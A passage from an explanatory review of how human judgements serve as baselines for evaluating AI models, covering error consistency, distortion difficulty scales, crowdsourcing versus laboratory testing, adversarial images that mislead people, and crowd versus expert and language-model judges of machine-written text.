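| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 63.4% |

At the strongest setting for vertical lines, the model's accuracy rose from 19.4 to 90.0 per cent. The pictures must therefore have contained a lot of information about the right category that the model had not been using and that people also missed. A distorted picture may still be identifiable even when people fail to identify it.

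That information may come from outside the object. At the strongest settings, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90 per cent of the object, and the researchers suspect that models use the remaining background. A strip of sea makes "boat" a good guess even if no part of the boat is visible. Such a guess earns full credit if it matches the answer key, but a coastguard who needs to know whether a boat is there could not rely on it.

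The model also had far more practice than the students, who warmed up on 90 pictures, half undistorted and half with distortions that were not in the test. Their scores show how well people do when they first see the test distortions, not how well they could do with training.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy but fail on different pictures. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for comparing people with machines, is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

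κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if the labels differ.

Suppose that a person and a machine each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so expected agreement is 0.82. Now suppose that both fail on the same four pictures and each fails alone on six others. Both are right on the remaining 84, so observed agreement is 0.84 + 0.04 = 0.88, and κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

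| Pictures that both get wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

Both observers are 90 per cent accurate in every row. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish the four pairs, even though the observers in the first pair never fail on the same picture and those in the last pair always do.

In the 2020 study, people who judged pictures of objects with the wrong surface texture had an average error consistency of 0.33 with each other. ResNet-50, a standard network, had only 0.07 with people. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the brain, also had 0.07 with people but 0.71 with ResNet-50, so it made much the same mistakes as an ordinary network.

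More accurate models do not always make more human-like mistakes. In the 2021 tests, Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate models made more human-like errors on the five sets where people were ahead, but not on the other 12, where models had overtaken people. On LAION-C, the models' error consistency with people was at most about 0.45. It is hard to judge how low that is because the researchers had only one human answer per picture and could not measure how consistent people were with each other.

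A person checking a machine's labels is more likely to catch its errors if the two have trouble with different pictures. But a machine meant as a model of human vision should make mistakes on the same pictures that people do.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ in terms of copying. If two observers are equally accurate, a κ of 0.33 is what would result if one copied the other's result, right or wrong, on a third of the pictures and worked independently on the rest. κ is harder to interpret when their accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high κ can go. If one observer is right on 90 per cent of the pictures and the other on 60 per cent, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 30 per cent. Their observed agreement is therefore at most 0.70, and the agreement expected by chance is 0.58, so κ cannot exceed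 (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29, even if the better observer fails only where the other does. If one observer is always right, κ is zero however the other performs.

In the published comparisons, people's accuracies were usually closer to each other's than to the models', so some of the gap in error consistency may reflect differences in accuracy.

The measure is also noisy. If the person and the machine in the example above had both failed on two pictures instead of four, with the same accuracies, κ would have been 0.11 instead of 0.33. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 trials, the margin of error can span about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 data. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, and pictures on which accuracy is around 75 per cent and no higher than 90.

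In a reanalysis of the 2021 results, which average over many conditions, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with models. But each model's margin of error overlapped with that of the next model in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely models resemble the brain, any of the top ten models could have been second on this measure. The evidence that people and machines make different mistakes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a ranking of the machines.

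### A scale based on what people can recognise

Researchers usually describe a distortion by its settings, such as the width of a blur or the amount of noise. Settings for different distortions can't be compared, and they don't show how hard a picture is to recognise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (March 2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues proposed measuring every distortion by how far it lowers human accuracy. They used 14 of the 17 sets from the 2021 laboratory tests, which had four participants for each type and strength of distortion.

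They first convert each person's accuracy *a* to a logit, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), because accuracies on clear pictures bunch up just below 100 per cent and logits spread them out. They then calculate Glass's Δ:

Δ = (average logit on distorted pictures − average logit on clear pictures) / standard deviation of the logits on clear pictures

The standard deviation measures how much people differ on clear pictures, so Δ expresses the damage from a distortion in units of that variation. The researchers divide by the same number for every distortion, so a distortion doesn't get a smaller score just because it affects some people much more than others.

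On clear pictures, the average logit was 2.14 (an accuracy of 89.5 per cent) and the standard deviation was 0.28. If everyone tested on a distortion had the same accuracy, the scores would be as follows.

| Accuracy on distorted pictures | Logit | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.73 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.41 | −6.2 |
| 25% | −1.10 | −11.6 |
| 6.25% (guessing) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

Xu and colleagues fitted overlapping bell curves to the scores and found that four curves described them best. They treat these as four levels of difficulty, or regimes:

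- **Reference:** the pictures are clear or barely altered, and people make few errors.
- **Near:** accuracy falls moderately, and people tend to fail on the same pictures and often choose the same wrong label.
- **Far:** accuracy falls further, and people's mistakes become more individual.
- **Extreme:** people are guessing, and their mistakes have almost nothing in common.

Separating these levels changed which machines looked most human. Models trained on images together with text made fairly human-like errors in both the near and far regimes. Among models trained on images alone, convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small neighbouring patches, matched people more closely in the near regime than vision transformers, a newer design, did. The order was reversed in the far regime, which an average over all strengths would have hidden. No model was as consistent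 with people as people were with each other.

In 11 of the 65 distorted conditions, human accuracy was not detectably above chance. Error consistency is uninformative in those conditions because people get pictures right by luck, so one person's successes don't predict another person's or a machine's. The expected κ is zero whether the machine gets 10 per cent of the pictures right or 90. Including such conditions in an average makes all machines look less human and more alike.

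Comparing accuracy is not much better, because when people are guessing, their score depends only on the number of options. A machine that scores 40 per cent leads them by 34 points on a test with 16 options but by only 15 on a test with four. Xu and colleagues therefore exclude the extreme regime when they compare machines with people.

The scale measures difficulty, which is not the same as unfamiliarity. A foggy road may be hard to make out even though it is a familiar sight, and people can easily recognise a bright green dog, which is unfamiliar. The scale is also based on only four people per condition, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, so other participants or longer viewing could move a distortion from one regime to another. A requester who tests a crowd would need to recalculate the scale from that crowd's answers.

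### Could a crowd replace the laboratory?

The 2018 and 2021 studies both explain that working in a laboratory instead of crowdsourcing let the researchers control the display time to the millisecond, calibrate the screen, fix the viewing distance, test each person's eyesight and prevent distractions. Some of these controls matter more for distorted pictures than for clear ones. A very low-contrast picture may be invisible on a dim laptop, and a blurred one can become easier to recognise when it appears smaller. A worker's equipment could therefore change how hard the distorted pictures are to recognise, which is what the researcher wants to measure.

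The most direct evidence on how much this matters comes from Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), who ran the same task in a laboratory and on Mechanical Turk in *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics*. They made 100 distorted versions of one landscape photograph and asked which of two versions was more like a third. In the laboratory, eight people answered 6,000 questions each over several sessions. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers ran 60 sessions of 2,000 or more questions, each with 20 gold questions. They excluded the answers from seven sessions (12 per cent) because the worker got more than a fifth of the gold questions wrong.

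Such questions have no correct answer, so Haghiri's team measured how predictable people's answers were. Like Tamuz's team, they used some of the answers to place the pictures on a map, then used the map to predict the rest. Even in the laboratory, the predictions could not be much more than 90 per cent accurate, because people who answered the same question three times matched their own most common answer only about 90 per cent of the time. The crowd's answers were typically about five percentage points less predictable than the laboratory's, and workers differed more from each other.

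Combining answers from about four sessions made the predictions roughly five points more accurate in both settings. Further sessions did not help, and predictions for the crowd stayed about five points less accurate than those for the laboratory. Even so, the crowd's map, based on 23 workers, looked very similar to the laboratory's. The researchers tested the crowd's map on individual workers' answers, so the gap may come from careless clicks, which are hard to predict from any map.

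A screened crowd was therefore a reasonable substitute for a laboratory for judging visible differences between pictures, at least in 2019. The result is much weaker evidence that a crowd can replace a laboratory for naming barely visible objects. Haghiri and colleagues chose comparisons partly because they expected them to depend less on the equipment, and they had no answer key to show whether the crowd recognised fewer objects.

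Careless workers would do more damage to a recognition score. Suppose that attentive people identify 75 per cent of the distorted pictures, and that 12 per cent of a crowd clicks at random among 16 categories. The crowd's accuracy would be 0.88 × 75 + 0.12 × 6.25, or about 67 per cent. A machine with 70 per cent accuracy would score higher than this crowd but lower than the attentive people.

Gold questions can remove many random clickers, but they should use clear pictures. If a requester uses heavily distorted ones, attentive workers will fail the check because they can't see the object. The workers who pass will be unusually good at recognising distorted pictures, or lucky, and the human score will be too high.

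Crowd workers could be most useful for collecting many answers to the same picture. In the 2018 experiments, different people saw different pictures, so Geirhos and his co-authors had to collect new data to compare individual mistakes. LAION-C also has only one human answer per picture. More answers from a crowd would show how much people agree, but they would come from a different setting. A requester could check how much the setting matters by giving some of the same pictures to people in a laboratory. None of these studies made that comparison for object recognition.

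## Deceptive and specialised inputs: when workers agree and are wrong

Requesters can tell from low agreement that a picture is too noisy to recognise, but they may get no such warning when a picture is misleading or a question needs knowledge that most workers lack. Workers can then feel sure of their answers, pass every attention check and still make the same mistake, which more votes will not correct.

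### Errors that people's answers define

An adversarial image is a picture altered or created to make a classifier mislabel it. In a well-known example, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a slight alteration that people don't notice. This is an error only if "panda" is still the correct label, which researchers usually decide by what people see.

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. One side submits a classifier that must answer "bird" or "bicycle" or decline to answer. The other side may submit any picture, and wins if the classifier confidently gives the wrong label. At least three paid workers decide what the picture shows. Each must be certain that it contains one of the two things and not the other, and "confident that no other tasker will guess" differently. The object must also be real, complete and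 unobstructed, and fill at least half the picture. If any worker is unsure, the organisers reject the picture.

Requiring unanimity keeps out most ambiguous pictures, but a persistent attacker may still get one accepted. If each worker has a 40 per cent chance of calling a blurry shape a definite bird, all three will do so 6.4 per cent of the time. If the attacker submits ten slightly different versions, and new workers judge each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 48 per cent. The rules allowed ten submissions a day. They also let the classifier's makers appeal to a review board of researchers, who could ask more workers or overrule the first ones with a public explanation.

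People score 100 per cent on the accepted pictures by construction, as they do on a similarity test that keeps only unanimous votes. The contest can therefore reveal a classifier's mistakes, but not mistakes that people share. A picture that fooled all the workers would get the wrong label unless someone appealed.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a formal definition for altered pictures. It has three conditions:

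- **Same meaning:** most people give the altered picture the same label as the original.
- **Successful attack:** the classifier labelled the original correctly but gives the altered picture a different label from the one most people choose.
- **Natural appearance:** people rate altered pictures, on average, about as real as unaltered ones.

The definition applies only to originals with exactly one correct label. Otherwise, an attacker could claim success when the classifier had merely named another object in the picture.

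Fazlija's team tested the condition about appearance with 346 screened participants from Prolific. Each rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers required evidence that the average ratings for real and altered pictures were within 0.2 points of each other, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. None of the six kinds of alteration met this standard. But participants did not name the objects, so the ratings don't show whether most people would still give the original labels.

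In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether pictures altered to fool classifiers also mislead people. They did not define an error as whatever differs from human judgement, because people could then never make one. They point out that whether a number is prime, for example, does not depend on what people say. They instead treated the original photograph's label as correct and assumed that the alterations were too small to change it.

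### Misled in a fraction of a second

Elsayed's team showed pictures to 38 people in a dimly lit room for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by a series of random patterns. Participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had altered some of the pictures so that classifiers would choose the wrong label of the pair. As a control, they turned the same alteration upside down and applied it to the same picture. The flipped version damages a picture about as much but hardly ever changes a classifier's answer.

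| Choice | People tested | Less accurate on altered than on clean pictures | Less accurate on altered than on flipped controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an average rise in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points over the flipped controls, with a moderate standardised effect size of 0.66.

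In another part of the experiment, neither label was correct. For example, people had to choose "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered to make classifiers call it a dog. If the alteration had no effect on people, they would choose the intended label half the time. They chose it significantly more often for all three pairs of labels, so the alterations pushed people towards a particular wrong answer and didn't just make the pictures harder to see.

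An alteration that misleads most workers in the same way can make a majority vote wrong. Participants often took one altered spider for a snake, and if most of a crowd did the same, "snake" would become the label. Elsayed and colleagues report that the pictures generally did not fool people with unlimited viewing time. But when Veerabadran's team repeated the cat-and-dog task online with no time limit, 50 participants got 13.5 per cent of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9 per cent of the controls. The alterations may have hidden useful details, which would also explain part of the effect in the laboratory.

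More viewing time therefore helps only partly. Elsayed and colleagues say that to study pictures that fool people even without a time limit, researchers will need "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans".

### What is it, and what would a machine call it?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to predict an image classifier's mistakes. They ran eight experiments on Mechanical Turk, most with 200 participants each. Several used 48 patterns that look like no particular object but that the classifier confidently gave labels such as "bagel" and "pinwheel". Participants saw a pattern with two labels, the classifier's and a random one from the same set, and chose which they thought was the classifier's. They were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

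For each experiment, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance would predict, which was never below 81 per cent. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that this measure shows that agreement exists but exaggerates how much there is. In two of the experiments, participants chose among all 48 labels for each of the 48 patterns, so a person clicking at random would match the machine once on average. Such a person has a 26.4 per cent chance of two or more matches, which counted as agreement, and a 37.2 per cent chance of exactly one. Half the participants with exactly one match also counted, so 45 per cent (26.4 + 18.6) of people clicking at random would count as agreeing with the machine.

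Dujmović and his co-authors instead calculated the average share of images on which people matched the machine. The last column below corrects these figures for guessing, as Cohen's kappa does.

| What participants chose between | Participants counted as agreeing | Average agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
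| The machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| 48 labels, guessing the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Eight images resembling television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Nine digits, guessing how the machine misread a tenth | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
| Two labels for an altered photograph | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
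| Two labels for an altered 3D object | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

People did much better with two labels than with 48, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on even half the patterns. This suggests they could often rule out a poor label but seldom knew which one the machine had chosen.

Dujmović's team then ran its own experiments on Prolific, with 200 people in each. In one, participants chose from four labels for each of ten of the patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, they chose the machine's label 49.8 per cent of the time, about twice the 25 per cent expected by chance. When the researchers picked wrong labels that also suited the picture, the rate fell to 28.5 per cent. For instance, the alternatives for a fluorescent orange curve that a machine had labelled "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

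In another experiment, at least nine of ten classifiers agreed on the label for each image. The researchers asked 20 people to suggest names for the images and used these to help choose the competing labels. New participants then chose the machines' label less often than chance. The classifiers agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time but with people only about 10 per cent of the time.

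Both teams' choices affected their results. Random alternative labels make it easy for people to match the machine, whereas Dujmović's team chose labels that were meant to make this hard. Funke and colleagues cite this work to show that the choice of images and labels can determine whether people and machines seem alike. The safest conclusion is that some of these images have visible features that suggest the machine's label, and that people can use those features when the other labels fit poorly.

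Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Someone who picks "bagel" for a round golden blob may likewise see only a resemblance, but a forced choice doesn't record that. Even the participants who were asked "What is this?" had to pick one of the 48 labels and could not say "nothing I recognise". The difference is clearer with the digits. People still see a 4 when a machine misreads an altered 4 as a 7, so the researchers removed the true digit from the options and asked participants to pick the machine's answer.

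A requester who confuses these questions can create an answer key that is wrong despite high agreement among workers. Suppose 74 per cent of workers choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for the golden blob. A majority vote of five workers will then produce "bagel" 89 per cent of the time, and a machine that calls the blob a bagel will be marked correct, although perhaps no worker believed it was one. To find out what people think a picture shows, the requester has to let them answer that it shows nothing recognisable.

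### A small bias and a large crowd

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much subtler alterations online, with no time limit. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The researchers could predict from the alterations which version classifiers would score as more cat-like, and measured how often people chose it.

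| The two versions | Participants | Chose the predicted version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to seem more cat-like to classifiers, and the same cat altered to seem less so | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that alteration mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

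Chance is 50 per cent. The last experiment is the most convincing because participants' choices between the same two pictures depended on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, so they could not have been simply picking the less damaged picture. The question was strange, though, because both pictures might show something unrelated, such as an omelette.

The effect was still detectable when no colour value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. With changes this small, people in the last experiment chose the predicted version 52 per cent of the time, while a classifier that had not been used to make the alterations chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. When people only had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors even with the largest changes, which were eight times as big.

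These alterations therefore pose little threat to an answer key that records what a picture shows. They matter more when workers supply preferences, such as which of two images looks closer to an original, because pooling many votes can turn a slight bias into a clear result, and reporting only the winner hides how close the vote was. If each worker independently has a 52 per cent chance of choosing the altered version, that version wins a majority vote among five workers 54 per cent of the time, among 101 workers about 66 per cent and among 1,001 about 90 per cent.

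### Fluent writing and untrained readers

Workers may also lack the knowledge to judge an input or the time to check it. Even the trained people who took the ImageNet test all misidentified the same nine photographs of dogs. Early warnings about judging writing came in 2021, when researchers were comparing GPT-2 and GPT-3, two older language models from OpenAI.

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reviewed 45 papers on machine-written stories, poems and similar texts. Most omitted crucial details of their Mechanical Turk tasks. The researchers also had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate stories. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, cites the study as a case where telling human from machine writing required experts.

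In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) measured how well untrained workers could tell human-written text from machine-generated text. They gave 780 people on Mechanical Turk five passages each, from stories, local news or recipes. Workers rated each passage on a four-point scale, from definitely or possibly human-written to possibly or definitely machine-generated. Half the passages came from people and half from one of the two models, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

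| | Human or GPT-2 | Human or GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| "Human" answers, by type of text | 55–65% | 62–66% |
| "Definitely" answers, by type of text | 50–52% | 48–52% |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.03–0.10 | 0.00–0.05 |

With GPT-3, workers did no better than guessing but were almost as confident as before. Alpha was close to zero, which did indicate a problem here. A requester who looked only at confidence, or collected a single answer per passage, would have missed this sign.

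Workers recognised only about 36 per cent of GPT-3's passages as machine-written. If they erred independently and had the same chance of being right on each passage, a majority vote of five workers would label 75 per cent of those passages "human", and a vote of eleven would label 83 per cent that way. The resulting labels would be consistent, which could make the problem look smaller, but they would mostly reflect the workers' belief that machines cannot write well.

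The workers' explanations support this reading. Clark and colleagues analysed 150 of them and found nearly twice as many comments on form, such as spelling and style, as on meaning. Workers disagreed about whether a spelling mistake suggested a human or a machine author. Many underestimated what the models could do.

Better screening might not have helped much. All the workers had approval rates above 95 per cent and more than 1,000 completed tasks, and the researchers had already rejected people who gave vague or copied explanations. *The Next Chapter* (2023) also admitted only workers who had passed a test of reading English stories, but gave them just two worked examples and no detailed training. The workers still disagreed widely about the quality of the stories, and the researchers concluded that professional authors or English teachers would have given more reliable ratings.

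Crowd workers may still be suitable for some judgements about writing. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a 2020 finding that crowds struggle to judge whether a summary is useful or repeats itself, but can judge other qualities if researchers interpret the results carefully.

### Closer to the crowd than its own members

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd workers with a language model as judges of chatbot replies. It tests six ways a chatbot can help people stay in control of their decisions, such as correcting false information. In one item, a student asks why a measure of a statistical model's fit gets worse as more variables are added, and wants guidance rather than the answer. A reply starts with ten points and loses seven if it gives the answer away, but a judge who doesn't know the answer may not notice this.

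In the study, 468 Prolific workers judged 900 replies, with an average of 5.2 judgements per reply. Agreement (alpha) was 0.320 between each worker and the average of the others, and 0.583 between o3, an OpenAI model, and the workers' average. The study included attention checks and gave workers much the same material as the model.

The model's higher figure does not prove that it judges better. As with the measures of image similarity, a machine can predict people well by giving the answer they tend to share. Suppose that each worker's score is the sum of a view that all workers share and a personal deviation, and that the deviations have twice the variance of the shared view. One worker's scores then have a correlation of 0.47 with the average of four others, while a machine that reproduces the shared view exactly has a correlation of 0.85 with the average of five workers. These correlations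 are the same whether or not the shared view is correct, so if all the workers overlook the same mistake in the chatbots' replies, the machine reaches 0.85 by overlooking it too.

Sturgeon and his co-authors say that crowd workers do not provide ground truth for this test. In the disagreements they reviewed between o3 and the workers, they tended to side with o3, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. This is some evidence that the model was right, but the researchers had also designed the scoring rules it applied. Three other language models mostly agreed with o3, with an alpha of at least 0.7 between any two of the four models, but models can share mistakes, as people can. A stronger test would use experts who did not know which judgements came from the model. The researchers recommend recruiting professional teachers to judge the items about learning.

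### What better judges cost

Attention checks don't show whether an attentive person can do the task. Fazlija's team invited 128 people to its first experiment and lost only five to failed attention checks. Another 17 failed a colour-vision test, although Prolific had already excluded people who said they were colour-blind. A further 16 failed a practice test, which required spotting the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. After other dropouts, 74 remained. Screening people with tests like these gives better evidence of whether careful viewers can detect an alteration, but the results no longer describe the public, which includes colour-blind people and people who rarely notice edits.

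Brief training is cheap but may achieve little. Clark's team tried three kinds of training on 1,170 new workers, who all judged human and GPT-3 passages. The table compares their pay per passage with what English teachers were paid to rate stories in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023).

| Judges | Pay per text |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers with no training | $0.25 |
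| The same task with advice on what to look for | $0.25 |
| With three practice passages and explanations | $0.35 |
| With three practice pairs, one human and one machine | $0.45 |
| English teachers rating stories | $0.70 |

Workers did best after the practice passages, when they got 55 per cent correct. This was a significant improvement overall, but not for stories, news or recipes separately. Training also makes scores harder to compare over time. Workers who have practised on GPT-3's writing learn what that model's mistakes look like, so a newer model may get a better score partly because the training no longer fits. If the requester updates the examples, a change in score could come from the new training as well as the new model.

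Experts may cost less than people expect, although the teachers' tasks were different, so the prices are only a rough guide. The teachers needed at most five hours for 200 stories, which works out at $28 an hour or more. They clearly preferred human stories to GPT-2's on every quality except grammar. On grammar, two of the three teachers rated the human stories higher, but the average showed no clear preference. With only three experts, one person's standards can change the result.

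Experts may also answer a different question from the crowd. Teachers can help judge whether a story is well constructed, but ordinary readers' opinions are a better guide to whether the public will enjoy it. A requester who switches from crowd workers to teachers should therefore have both groups judge some of the same items. At the teachers' rate, three teachers could judge 200 shared stories for $420.

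Extra time and tools can help people use their knowledge or add to it. The annotators who relabelled ImageNet in 2026 had a website of wildlife photographs. But people with reference material are a different baseline from people without it, and a fair comparison would give the machine the same access. If the tool is itself a language model, the human score may partly measure the model. Fazlija and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, consistently flagged altered pictures for four of the six kinds of alteration. They suggest using it for a first check, but people would still have to judge the pictures it missed.

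A requester who can't afford to have experts check every item can have them check a sample. The sample should include items on which the crowd was unanimous, because checking only disputed items would miss the mistakes that everyone shares. If 5 per cent of the unanimous labels are wrong, a random sample of 60 unanimous labels has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. The experts should label these items without seeing the crowd's answers, which could sway them.
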